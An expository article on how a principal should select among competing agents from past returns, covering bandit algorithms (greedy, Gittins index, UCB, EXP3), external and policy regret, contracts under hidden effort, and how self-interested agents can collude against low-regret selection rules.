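# Choosing among competing agents from their past returns

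## The selection problem and its terms

A university endowment picks a fund manager each year, and a firm picks one of several contractors whenever it has a repair job. In both cases, a *principal* repeatedly chooses one of several *agents* to act on her behalf. She cannot directly measure how good an agent is or how hard the agent works, so she can judge agents only by what they delivered when she hired them.

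A principal who selects among people with interests of their own needs two bodies of theory. The theory of *multi-armed bandits*, which goes back to work by Thompson in 1933, deals with repeated choice among options of unknown quality. Its name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and its options, called arms, have no interests of their own. Contract theory, which dates to Holmström's work in the late 1970s, deals with paying someone whose effort the payer cannot see. Its classical form has a single agent, so it does not address whom to hire.

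### One round

Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024) state the problem in full in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, with $k$ agents and $T$ rounds. Before the first round, the principal fixes a selection rule, which chooses an agent based on her record so far, and all the agents learn the rule. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The principal picks an agent or takes the *outside option*: she hires nobody in that round and collects a known payoff, usually set to zero.
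2. The chosen agent decides how much effort to put in, anywhere from 0 to 1. Effort is costly to the agent, and the principal does not see it.
3. Effort, circumstances and chance together produce an outcome. Its value to the principal is the *return*, a number between −1 and 1. More effort never lowers the expected return.
4. The principal pays the agent under a *contract*, a rule that sets a payment for each possible return. She keeps the return minus the payment, and the agent keeps the payment minus the cost of effort.
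5. The principal adds the agent's name and the return to her record.

For the endowment, the circumstances are the state of the markets, and the outside option is an index fund. Returns are measured relative to the index, so the outside option is worth zero and a manager's return can be negative.

The principal sees an agent's return but not the effort or, in this model, the circumstances behind it, so a return of 0.4 may come from a diligent agent in a bad year or an idle one in a good year. She also does not learn what the other agents would have delivered in the same round, a condition that Slivkins (2019) calls *bandit feedback* in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. An investor who buys one stock each morning has *full feedback*, because by evening she knows how every other stock moved. A shop that sells a song at one price is in between, because it learns that the customer would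 also have bought at any lower price.

### Always hiring the best-looking agent

Under bandit feedback, the principal learns about an agent only by hiring them. *Bandit Problems*, Bergemann and Välimäki's survey of the economic literature, describes the resulting trade-off between *exploration*, trying out each arm to find the best, and *exploitation*, playing the arm believed to be best. The simplest rule is pure exploitation, which means hiring whoever has the highest average return so far. Computer scientists call this the greedy rule.

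The greedy rule, which always hires the agent with the highest average return so far, can fail after a single unlucky round. Suppose agent A succeeds (a return of 1) in 70% of rounds and agent B in 40%, with a return of 0 otherwise, and the principal tries each of them once. With probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, A fails and B succeeds. A's average is then zero, while B's can fall but never reach zero, because its first success stays in the record. The principal therefore hires B in every later round and never sees the further returns from A that could correct her. In this case she loses an expected 0.3 per round compared with always hiring A. Averaged over all outcomes of the first two trials, she loses at least 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036 per round, however long she continues. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives this kind of failure as the classic example.

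A longer trial period does not eliminate the risk of getting stuck with B, the worse agent. With ten trials each, the chance that A fails every time is only about six in a million, but the principal can also get stuck if A's average ends the trial period a little below B's and B's average then holds up. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that the probability of getting stuck this way scales with the gap between the two agents' true averages, and essentially does not fall exponentially as the trials lengthen. The principal's total shortfall then grows in proportion to $T$. For agents of fixed quality, rules that deliberately go back to uncertain agents can hold the growth to the order of $\log T$.

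Slivkins and colleagues showed that the greedy rule succeeds exactly when learning a poor option's true average is enough to identify it as poor. For instance, if the principal knows that two agents' averages add up to 1, an agent whose average settles at 0.4 must be the worse of the two. A principal choosing among unrelated contractors seldom has such a link, and she can infer nothing about A from B's 40%.

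### What the outside option adds

The principal's outside option is to hire nobody, which guarantees her zero per round whatever the agents do. Because she knows this payoff in advance, luck can distort only one record when she compares an agent with it, instead of two when she compares agents with each other. If an agent's average is clearly below zero after many rounds, she can drop that agent without having tried anyone else.

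She can also use a known payoff to limit her experiments. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to test new versions of its website but must never have earned less than 90% of what its existing site would have earned by then. Suppose the existing site earns 1 per round. Each round with it puts the company 0.1 above the required minimum, so after nine such rounds the company can spend one round on a version that earns nothing. Under the rule Wu and colleagues propose, the company explores when its accumulated surplus would cover a bad result, and otherwise uses the existing site. When returns vary at random around fixed averages, meeting the 90% minimum this way adds an extra amount to the company's shortfall, whereas their naive alternative, which builds up the whole surplus before exploring at all, multiplies the shortfall.

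The principal learns nothing about the agents in rounds when she takes the outside option. If she switches to it permanently after a few bad returns, she makes the same mistake as she would under the greedy rule. The agent she gave up on may have been unlucky, and since the outside option's payoff is already known, receiving it will never give her a reason to try that agent again.

### External regret and policy regret

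The usual benchmark for a selection rule is the best single agent, and the principal's *regret* is her shortfall against it. If agents respond to how she treats them, though, "what the best agent would have delivered" can mean two things.

Let $i_1, \dots, i_T$ be the agents the principal hires, and let $r_t(i_1, \dots, i_t)$ be the return in round $t$. Writing the return as a function of all her choices so far allows an agent's behaviour to depend on them. *External regret* is

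$$R(T) = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(i_1, \dots, i_{t-1}, i) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(i_1, \dots, i_t).$$

*Policy regret* is

$$P(T) = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(i, \dots, i) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(i_1, \dots, i_t).$$

Where chance plays a part, one takes expectations. The sum on the right, her actual total, is the same in both. In external regret the benchmark puts agent $i$ into each round but leaves everyone's behaviour as it was under her actual choices. In policy regret the benchmark is the total she would have received if she had hired $i$ from the start and never anyone else, with $i$ behaving accordingly. The two coincide when agents ignore her past choices. A rule has low regret, on either measure, when regret divided by $T$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. (Swap regret, a stricter relative of external regret, matters once the principal cannot charge agents for losses.)

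*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that the external benchmark is odd when others react to the principal's choices, because it assumes that everyone responds to one sequence of choices while the principal secretly makes another.

External regret and policy regret can differ greatly. In one example, agent A delivers 0.6 per round while its job is at risk and 0.3 when its job is guaranteed, and agent B always delivers 0.2. Over 100 rounds the principal hires A 80 times and B 20 times, and A's job stays at risk because she keeps trying B. Her total is 48 + 4 = 52. External regret compares this with 100 rounds of A at 0.6, or 60, which gives a regret of 8. Policy regret compares it with 100 rounds of A at 0.3, or 30, because A's job would be guaranteed if she always hired it. This gives a regret of −22.

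In the opposite case, A delivers 0.3 when insecure and 0.6 when secure, perhaps because learning the principal's business is worthwhile only if A expects to stay.

| | Her total | External benchmark | External regret | Policy benchmark | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works harder under threat | 52 | 60 | 8 | 30 | −22 |
| A works better when secure | 28 | 30 | 2 | 60 | 32 |

In the top row, the principal earns more than she would have by appointing any one agent permanently. In the bottom row, her external regret is only 2, and she could bring it closer to zero by trying B less often, but she earns less than half of what she would have by appointing A permanently.

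*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that there are payoffs for which low regret of one kind forces high regret of the other. For example, suppose a careful contractor returns 0.6 and leaves the site in good order. A hasty one returns 1 on a site in good order but only 0.2 on a neglected one, and always leaves the site neglected. After the hasty one, the careful one spends a round on repairs and returns 0. Hiring the careful contractor every time returns 0.6 per round, the best steady result. But in every round the hasty one would have returned more, by 0.4 on a site in good order or 0.2 on a neglected one, so each hiring of the careful contractor adds at least 0.2 to external regret. The principal can keep external regret low only by nearly always hiring the hasty one, and then she earns about 0.2 per round.

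For a principal deciding whether to offer someone a permanent post, policy regret is the more natural measure, but it can be an easy standard to meet. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies agents who receive the return and decide how much of it to pass on. An agent whom the principal always chooses has no reason to pass on anything. The policy benchmark is then zero, so a principal who receives nothing has no policy regret.

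### Why guarantees need assumptions about agents

Arora, Dekel and Tewari also proved that no selection rule can keep policy regret low against every possible pattern of reaction. Any rule hires some agent $y$ in the first round with a probability $p$ above zero. Suppose that if the principal hires $y$ first, every agent returns 0 from the second round on, and that if she hires anyone else first, every agent always returns 1. With probability $p$ she loses everything after the first round, while a principal who had always hired some other agent would have lost nothing. Her policy regret is therefore about $pT$, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. She can't reduce it later, because her first choice determines all later returns. Her external regret is zero, since from then on it makes no difference whom she hires.

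Any guarantee requires ruling out such reactions, for example by limiting the agents' memory. If agents respond only to the principal's last $m$ choices, she can hire in blocks longer than $m$ rounds and treat each block's average as a single return. Only the first $m$ rounds of a block are then affected by her choices in earlier blocks. With blocks of ten rounds, the careful contractor averages 0.54 or 0.6 and the hasty one 0.28 or 0.2, so she ranks them correctly. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that a standard bandit algorithm with ordinary regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ has policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ when run on blocks of suitable length.

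Limited memory describes fund managers poorly, because they also look ahead to the next review. The other approach is to make assumptions about what agents want. The agents in the proof gained nothing from their behaviour. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues found that the two kinds of regret no longer conflict in a game between two players who both learn for their own benefit, using methods that do not react too sharply to the other's recent moves. Braverman and colleagues concluded that a good selection rule must use the agents' self-interest, and the main tool for that is the contract.

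### Contracts, hidden effort and commitment

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) defines contract design as using payments that depend on outcomes to motivate effort. The difficulty is *hidden effort*, which economists call moral hazard. The principal cannot see what the agent did, only a result that depends partly on luck. If she could see the agent's actions, she would choose the one worth most to her after costs and pay the agent's cost if, and only if, the agent took it. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) uses this arrangement as a benchmark.

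*Hidden ability*, or adverse selection, is a separate difficulty that arises when agents differ in ways that they know and the principal does not. In *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (2022), for example, each agent's cost per unit of effort is private. Past returns reflect both effort and ability, so a principal who sees a poor return cannot tell whether the agent lacked ability or effort.

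The *linear contract*, which comes up most often, pays the agent a fixed share of the return. If the share is 10% of the gain over the index and the fund trails the index by $5 million, the manager owes the principal $500,000, which few managers would agree to. *Limited liability* is the condition that money flows only from the principal to the agent. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) includes it in the definition of a contract by allowing no negative payments.

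A small calculation shows how a contract and the threat of dismissal work together, and where figures like 0.6 and 0.3 could come from. Suppose there is no luck, and an effort of $a$ produces a return of $a$ at a cost to the agent of $a^2/2$. The contract pays a fee of 0.1 plus 30% of the return. An agent with a guaranteed job maximises $0.1 + 0.3a - a^2/2$, so he chooses $a = 0.3$ and gains 0.145 per round after the cost of effort. At an effort of 0.6 he would gain only 0.1. If the principal dismisses anyone who returns less than 0.6, an agent who works less gains an extra 0.045 today but loses at least 0.145 in later rounds, so he works at 0.6 in every round but the last. The principal then keeps 0.32 per round after paying him, compared with 0.11 if his job were guaranteed. With luck included, the threat is less precise, since a hard-working agent may also return 0.3 and lose the job.

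The threat works only if the agent believes it. Suppose the agent slackens, and the only replacement returns 0.2. Under the same contract the principal would keep 0.04 per round from the replacement and 0.11 from the slack agent, so she would rather keep the slack agent, and an agent who foresees this has no reason to work at 0.6. *Commitment* is the principal's ability to bind herself to a selection rule, even where she would later prefer to break it. Collina and colleagues assume that the principal has this ability.

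Once the selection rule is fixed, the agents are playing a game with one another, because each one's chance of work depends on what the others deliver. The usual prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent would gain by changing strategy alone. Braverman and colleagues use an approximate version, in which no agent would gain more than a small amount. The same rule can have many equilibria, and in some of them the agents use threats to maintain an arrangement that suits them. Collina and colleagues therefore give their guarantees for *non-responsive* equilibria, in which no agent's behaviour depends on what the other agents did, and for *monotone* rules, under which a higher return never lowers an agent's chance of later work.

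## Agents of fixed quality: when an unknown agent is worth a trial

Suppose agents do not react to the selection rule. A contractor does the same work whether the principal hires them every month or once a year, and the returns vary only by chance around a fixed average. Incentives then don't matter, and the principal's only problem is that she does not know the averages.

### A trial worked through

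The smallest case has one unknown agent and an outside option, which Lattimore and Szepesvári call a one-armed bandit in *Bandit Algorithms*. Each job returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A good agent succeeds with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and the principal thinks the agent is equally likely to be either. The outside option returns 0.6 per round. An untried agent succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so for a single round she prefers the outside option. A trial can be worthwhile only because of what she learns from it.

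A good agent is four times as likely to succeed as a bad one. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds that the agent is good by four and each failure divides them by four, so the agent's record affects the odds only through the number of successes minus the number of failures.

| Successes minus failures | Probability that the agent is good | Probability that the next job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
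| −1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 |

To decide whether to try the agent, she works backwards from the last round, a method called backward induction.

- **One round left.** She hires the agent only if successes are ahead, since 0.68 is more than 0.6 and 0.5 is less.
- **Two rounds left.** Trying a new agent is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.14, against 1.2 from the outside option. If the agent is one success ahead, hiring is worth 0.68 + 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 1.392, so she hires.
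- **Three rounds left.** Trying a new agent is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.392 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.796. The outside option pays 1.8, so she still declines, though only just.
- **Four rounds left.** She first needs the value of an agent who is one success ahead with three rounds to go. It is 0.68 + 0.68 × 1.529 + 0.32 × 1.2 = 2.104, where 1.529 is what she expects from two more rounds with an agent who is two ahead. Trying a new agent is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.104 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.452. The outside option pays 2.4, so the trial is worth it.

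The trial lowers her expected return in the first round by 0.1 whatever the horizon, because she gives up 0.6 for an expected 0.5. It also gives her an even chance of finding an agent worth keeping. With two rounds to follow, such an agent is worth 0.192 more than the outside option, and half of that is 0.096, slightly less than the loss. With three rounds to follow, the agent is worth 0.304 more, and half of that is 0.152, which is more than the loss. The trial's advantage over the outside option grows to 0.111 with five rounds in all and 0.177 with six.

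Whether an unknown agent is worth a trial depends on the decision-maker's horizon. If each trustee of a fund serves for three rounds and cares only about those, no trustee will ever try this agent, however many trustees follow. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a succession of decision-makers who each control a fixed number of rounds, see the whole record, and may skip a round for a payoff of zero. Each of them explores a little for their own benefit, but however long the fixed term, there is a positive probability that the better of two agents gets only a handful of trials in all, and the expected shortfall grows in proportion to time.

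### Dropping a good agent

When the principal takes the outside option, their beliefs about the unknown agent stay the same and fewer rounds remain, so a trial that was not worthwhile before is still not worthwhile. The best policy is therefore to use the unknown agent up to some stopping point and take the known payoff from then on, as Kleinberg (2017) describes in *Multi-Armed Bandits and the Gittins Index*.

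In the four-round example, she drops the agent if the first job fails. She also drops the agent if the second job fails, because she is then back at even odds with two rounds left. She drops a good agent with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 and a bad one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. About 27% of the agents she drops are good, and she never finds out which ones.

She is right to follow this plan, even though it sometimes drops a good agent after bad luck. She expects 3.016 if the agent is good and 1.888 if the agent is bad, which averages to 2.452, and no other plan does better. Keeping good agents after bad luck would mean keeping more bad ones too.

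### The Gittins index

With several unknown agents, backward induction has to track every combination of their records, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. John Gittins found a way round this in the 1970s. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (Wang, 2023) explains that the key was to add the option of giving up altogether in return for a fixed payment. This lets the principal assess each agent separately, as she did in the example.

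Take one agent with a given record and vary the outside payment. If it is high enough, she drops the agent, and if it is low enough, she carries on. The *Gittins index* is the payment per round at which she is indifferent. Suppose she discounts a return $t$ rounds away by $\beta^t$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, as she would if the whole business had a chance $1-\beta$ of ending after each round. The index is then

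$$G = \max_{\tau} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t\right]},$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's return and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop, which always allows at least one round. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (2026) describes this as the highest discounted average return attainable by choosing when to stop. For an agent of uncertain quality it exceeds the plain expected return, because the principal can quit if things go badly.

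If $\beta = 0.9$, so that the business lasts ten rounds on average, the best stopping rule for the new agent in the example is to drop it as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. Under that rule, a good agent works for 7.87 discounted rounds on average and a bad one for 1.50. The index is (0.8 × 7.87 + 0.2 × 1.50) / (7.87 + 1.50) = 0.704, although the agent's expected return is only 0.5. The same calculation gives the index for agents with other records.

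| Record | Index, $\beta = 0.9$ | Index, $\beta = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| New agent | 0.704 | 0.787 |
| One failure behind | 0.541 | 0.752 |
| Two failures behind | 0.348 | 0.645 |
| Three failures behind | 0.246 | 0.450 |

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the rule for choosing between an agent and a sure payoff, which is to try the agent if its index is higher than the payoff and avoid it if the index is lower. With an outside option of 0.6, the principal with $\beta = 0.9$ gives up when the agent's failures exceed its successes by one, and the more patient principal gives up when they exceed them by three. A good agent's failures exceed its successes by $k$ at some point with probability $(0.2/0.8)^k$. The impatient principal therefore gives up on a good agent with probability 25%, and the patient one with probability 1.6%.

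However patient she is, an optimal chooser always has a positive chance of settling on an inferior option when agents are independent and returns are discounted, as Francetich and Kreps (2023) note in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*. Economists have known of this effect since Rothschild (1974) showed in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* that a seller who experiments optimally with prices may never learn which price is best. Brezzi and Lai (2000) established it for a general class of such problems in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*.

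### Choosing the highest index

Gittins's theorem says that, with several agents, the principal does best by always hiring the one with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates why the obvious alternatives fail, using a one-off search problem called Pandora's box. A searcher already holds a prize of 10 and may open one or both of two boxes at a cost of 1 each, but can keep only one prize. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty.

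Suppose a searcher has a sure prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes, keeping the best prize she finds. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If she could open only one box, box 1 would be the better choice, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. If she can open both, it is better to start with the long shot, box 2, because she can fall back on box 1. Opening box 1 only if box 2 is empty is worth 11.4, while the reverse order is worth 11.3. The index of a box is the sure prize at which the expected improvement from opening the box equals its cost. It is 12 for box 1, since 1/2 × (14 − 12) = 1, and 13 for box 2, since 1/5 × (18 − 13) = 1. Opening the box with the higher index first therefore gives the right order.

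The theorem needs several conditions.

- The principal hires one agent at a time, and the agents she does not hire stay as they were. This rules out skills that fade without practice.
- One agent's returns carry no information about the others. Wang shows that this can be relaxed when the agents are linked only through a shared history that the principal knows.
- In the repeated problem, the horizon is infinite and she discounts at a constant rate.
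- She has a correct prior, meaning that she knows how common good and bad agents are.

Without discounting, the index rule can choose the wrong agent. Suppose there are two rounds and no discounting. Agent C is equally likely to be one that always succeeds or one that always fails. Agent D has a 2/7 chance of being one that always succeeds, and otherwise succeeds half the time. The two-round index is 0.667 for C and 0.674 for D, so the index rule hires D first, for an expected total of 1.286 successes. Starting with C gives 1.321. The index is calculated with a fixed payment as the fallback, but the actual fallback is the other agent. If C fails, D is still available and succeeds with probability 0.643, whereas if D fails, both agents have only a 0.5 chance of success.

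However, the loss from using the index over a fixed number of rounds is small. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) proves that the index strategy has near-optimal regret for normally distributed returns. In the paper's experiments, a version of the index rule did better than standard alternatives.

### Explore-then-commit

Many principals cannot state a prior, but regret is a standard that does not need one. External and policy regret are the same here. Suppose there are $K$ agents with returns between 0 and 1, and $T$ rounds, with $T$ known in advance. The simplest sensible rule is *explore-then-commit*.

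1. Hire each agent $N$ times.
2. Compute each agent's average return.
3. Hire the agent with the highest average in every remaining round.

Slivkins derives the best $N$ by weighing two losses. The trial loses up to $N$ in reward for each inferior agent. Except with negligible probability, each average then lies within $\sqrt{2 \log T / N}$ of the truth, so the chosen agent can be worse than the best by at most twice that margin in each later round. A longer trial raises the first loss and lowers the second. Balancing them gives an $N$ of about $T^{2/3}$ and regret of order $T^{2/3}(K \log T)^{1/3}$. Over a million rounds and ignoring logarithms, the principal tries each agent for 10,000 rounds, then loses about 0.01 per round, or about 10,000 over the remaining rounds.

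*Epsilon-greedy* spreads exploration across all rounds. In each round, the principal hires a random agent with small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise hires the one with the best average so far. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$, regret has the same order as under explore-then-commit, but the bound holds at every round $t$, not just at the end.

### Upper confidence bounds

Both rules fix the amount of exploration in advance, whatever the returns show. The *upper-confidence-bound* rule (UCB) lets it depend on the record.

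1. Hire each agent once.
2. In each later round, give each agent a score equal to the average return so far plus $\sqrt{2 \log T / n}$, where $n$ is the number of times she has hired that agent.
3. Hire the agent with the highest score.

The added term is a margin of error, so the score is the highest average still plausible for that agent. Suppose $T$ is 1,000 and agent A has averaged 0.7 over 400 rounds, for a score of 0.886. Agent B has averaged 0.4 over 50 rounds but scores 0.926, so the principal hires B. If B keeps averaging 0.4, B's score falls below A's after nine more rounds, and the principal returns to A.

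The rule also avoids the greedy principal's trap. If A fails its first job and B succeeds, A's score is 3.72 and B's is 4.72, so she hires B again. Even if B succeeds again, its margin shrinks and its score falls to 3.63, below A's 3.72, so she goes back to A.

The principal hires an inferior agent only if that agent's score exceeds the best agent's score, which is almost certainly at least the best agent's true average. The inferior agent's true average must then lie within twice that agent's margin of error of the best agent's true average. If the gap between the two true averages is $\Delta$, the principal hires the inferior agent in at most about $8 \log T / \Delta^2$ rounds and loses $\Delta$ in each, for a total loss of order $\log T / \Delta$. This bound is useless when the gaps are tiny, but each wrong choice then loses little. Combining the two cases gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT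 \log T}$ whatever the averages are. No rule can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{KT}$.

Unlike explore-then-commit, UCB gives clearly worse agents fewer jobs than agents close to the best. Over a million rounds, UCB gives an agent whose average return is 0.5 below the best agent's at most about 440 jobs, which lowers the total return by at most about 220. Explore-then-commit, with $N$ set to 24,000 for the worst case, gives that agent 24,000 jobs and lowers the total return by 12,000.

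One could instead end the trial period as soon as the data clearly favor one agent. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, 2016) worked out exactly how much this reduces regret for two agents with normally distributed returns of variance 1. The figures below give the lowest achievable regret for large $T$, as a multiple of $\log T / \Delta$.

| Rule | Gap $\Delta$ known | Gap $\Delta$ unknown |
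|---|---|---|
| Trial period of fixed length, then commit | 4 | no suitable length exists |
| Alternate until the data are clear, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Keep adjusting throughout | 1/2 | 2 |

Letting the evidence decide when the trial ends reduces regret to the order of $\log T$, but regret is still twice as high as necessary. Garivier and colleagues point out that having to commit hurts the principal when the agent who looked better at first goes on to disappoint. Alternating evenly between the agents also adds to regret, because the principal ends the trial comparing two equally uncertain averages. A principal who keeps adjusting hires the better agent most of the time, so she knows that agent's average almost exactly and is uncertain only about the other. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) rederives the bounds and notes that they depend on requiring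 even alternation. If the principal could hire as she liked before committing, a rule like UCB that never commits would count as explore-then-commit.

*Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) points out that rules with separate stages still have a practical advantage, because the principal needs to see results only when a stage ends. In a clinical trial, where outcomes take months to appear, that can matter more than a factor of two.

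### Returns that follow no fixed average

All these rules rely on past averages to predict future returns. If returns can follow any pattern, UCB can fail badly. Because it involves no randomness, some sequence of returns gives 0 to the agent UCB picks in each round and 1 to all the others.

With *multiplicative weights*, the principal chooses agents at random. She gives every agent a weight, raises it after each round by a percentage that grows with the agent's return in that round, and hires each agent with probability proportional to their weight. She needs full feedback, meaning the returns of all agents and not only the one she hired, because she updates every weight. Over $T$ rounds with $K$ agents, her external regret is of order $\sqrt{T \log K}$. This bound does not extend to policy regret when agents react to her choices.

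*EXP3* adapts the method to bandit feedback. The principal divides the return she sees by the probability of choosing that agent, and counts zero for every other agent. A return of 0.5 from an agent she had a 10% chance of hiring counts as 5. Since she hires that agent one time in ten, the estimate is right on average. The estimates are much noisier than the true returns, and the regret rises to order $\sqrt{KT \log K}$.

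## Agents who can keep part of the return

Braverman and colleagues proved that agents who can keep part of what they earn on a principal's behalf can leave her with almost nothing, even if she uses EXP3 to choose among them. Her external regret stays low, because EXP3 keeps it low whatever pattern the returns follow, including one the agents choose to suit themselves.

### The skimming model

A farmer sends each week's crop to one of several traders in a distant market. The trader sells the crop, keeps some of the money and sends back the rest. The farmer never learns the sale price and sees only what comes back.

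Braverman and colleagues model such cases with $K$ agents and $T$ rounds. The agent who gets the job in a round receives a private reward between 0 and 1, which varies by chance around that agent's own mean. The agent decides how much of the reward to pass to the principal as her return and keeps the rest. The other agents get nothing in that round. The principal announces her selection rule before the first round, and each agent wants to keep as much as possible over all $T$ rounds.

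Each trader's average sale price is fixed and does not depend on effort, so only the split between trader and farmer can vary. The farmer, who is the principal, pays no wage, so she can influence traders only by choosing whom to hire next.

What the agents can do together depends on what they know about each other. In the *explicit* version of the model, every agent sees who got each job and how much that agent passed on. In the *tacit* version, the agents see only who got the job.

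### Competing or sharing the market

Suppose agent A receives 1 whenever the principal hires it, and agent B receives 0.8. If they compete, A passes on slightly more than 0.8 each time. B cannot match that without a loss, so a principal who follows past returns eventually hires A almost every time.

If instead neither agent passes on any of the return, the principal has no reason to prefer either one and, using a rule such as EXP3, will hire each about half the time.

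| | A keeps per round | B keeps per round | Principal receives per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B compete | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A and B share the market | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Sharing wastes some value because B does half the jobs and earns less from them than A would. Both agents still prefer sharing to competing.

Neither agent ever passed any of the return to the principal under sharing, so her external regret is zero and she cannot tell from it that anything is wrong.

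The arrangement is fragile, though, because if B passes on nothing, A could pass on 0.01 per job, keep 0.99 and win nearly every job. Braverman and colleagues show how the agents can deter this by exploiting the principal's selection rule. Let $\delta$ be the largest external regret her rule can incur over $T$ rounds, whatever the returns.

### When agents see each other's payments

If payments are visible, each agent can pass on nothing until the other agent pays, and everything from then on.

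The argument is simplest for two agents who each receive 1 per job. Suppose A breaks the agreement to pass on nothing and passes on 0.01 in round 1,000. From then on, B passes on 1 whenever it is hired. Always hiring B would bring the principal 1 per round, so a rule with regret of at most $\delta$ must collect all but $\delta$ of that. Each round produces only 1, so A can keep at most $\delta$ in total over the remaining rounds, plus whatever it kept in round 1,000. Because $\delta$ grows more slowly than $T$, the most A can gain per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. Keeping the agreement is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which the principal receives exactly zero.

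B's threat works because the principal's rule is good in the ordinary sense that it reliably shifts jobs towards whichever agent pays more. B can therefore be sure of taking the jobs from A by paying more.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt B, which would keep none of the return. A Nash equilibrium does not require that B would be willing to carry it out, but Collina and colleagues' non-responsive equilibria exclude such threats.

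### When agents see only who got the job

If payments are hidden, A can undercut B in secret, and B notices only that it is getting fewer jobs. B may also get fewer jobs without any cheating, because a randomised rule can drift towards one agent by chance. The agents therefore use small payments to keep their shares equal.

With two agents, the strategy is for an agent to pass on a small amount if it has had fewer jobs and is less likely to get the next one, and otherwise to pass on nothing. With any number of agents, the agent who gets the job passes on

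$$\theta(1-p), \qquad \theta = \sqrt{K\delta/T},$$

where $p$ was its probability of getting that job. An agent whom the principal already favours pays little, which makes it look worse to her. An agent whom she neglects pays more, which makes it look better.

Because the principal's regret is low, she must then divide the jobs almost equally. Take two agents, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be their chances of getting the job in some round. Hiring B for certain would have brought her $\theta p_A$, while her expected return is $2\theta p_A p_B$. The difference is $\theta p_A (1 - 2p_B)$, which is at least $\theta(\tfrac12 - p_B)$. Summed over the rounds, her regret against B is therefore at least $\theta$ times the expected number of jobs by which B falls short of half. Since her regret is at most $\delta$, this expected shortfall is at most $\delta/\theta$.

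Suppose there are a million rounds and $\delta$ is 5,000. Then $\theta$ is 0.1, and neither agent falls more than about 50,000 jobs short of its half. With equal chances, each agent passes on 0.05 per job. A keeps 0.475 per round on average and B keeps 0.375, both far more than they would get by competing. The principal receives 0.05 per round instead of 0.8.

Each agent also threatens to pass on its entire return from then on if its jobs ever fall more than a set number below an equal share. If A passes on extra to take B's jobs, A gains until B's shortfall exceeds that number. After that, A must pass on about 0.8 per job to keep getting work, which leaves it with 0.2.

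Over $T$ rounds, the principal's total return is of order $\sqrt{KT\delta}$, and an agent can gain at most that order by deviating. If $\delta$ is of order $\sqrt{T}$, her total return is of order $T^{3/4}$, so her return per round falls towards zero like $T^{-1/4}$.

### The gap between the agents

Equal sharing works only if the best agent prefers it to winning outright. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the best and second-best means. The best agent keeps about $\mu_1/K$ per round by sharing and about $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ by competing, so the condition is

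$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 \le \mu_1/K.$$

With two agents, equal sharing holds as long as the weaker one earns at least half as much as the stronger. With ten, the second-best must earn at least 90% as much as the best. The more agents there are, the closer the top two must be for equal sharing to hold.

Two agents can get around the condition by splitting the jobs unequally. If A receives 1 per job and B only 0.4, A would keep 0.6 per round by competing but only 0.5 from an equal split. If A gets 70% of the jobs, it keeps 0.7 per round and B keeps 0.12, so both do better than by competing. Braverman and colleagues show that two agents can maintain any such division with the same kind of small payments, however much their returns differ.

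### How likely the collusion is

These theorems show that for every rule with low regret against arbitrary returns, there are agents for whom a bad equilibrium exists. They do not show that agents would find it, and the same rule may also have equilibria that are good for the principal. To follow the strategy, agents must also know the principal's rule exactly and be able to work out their own chance of getting the next job.

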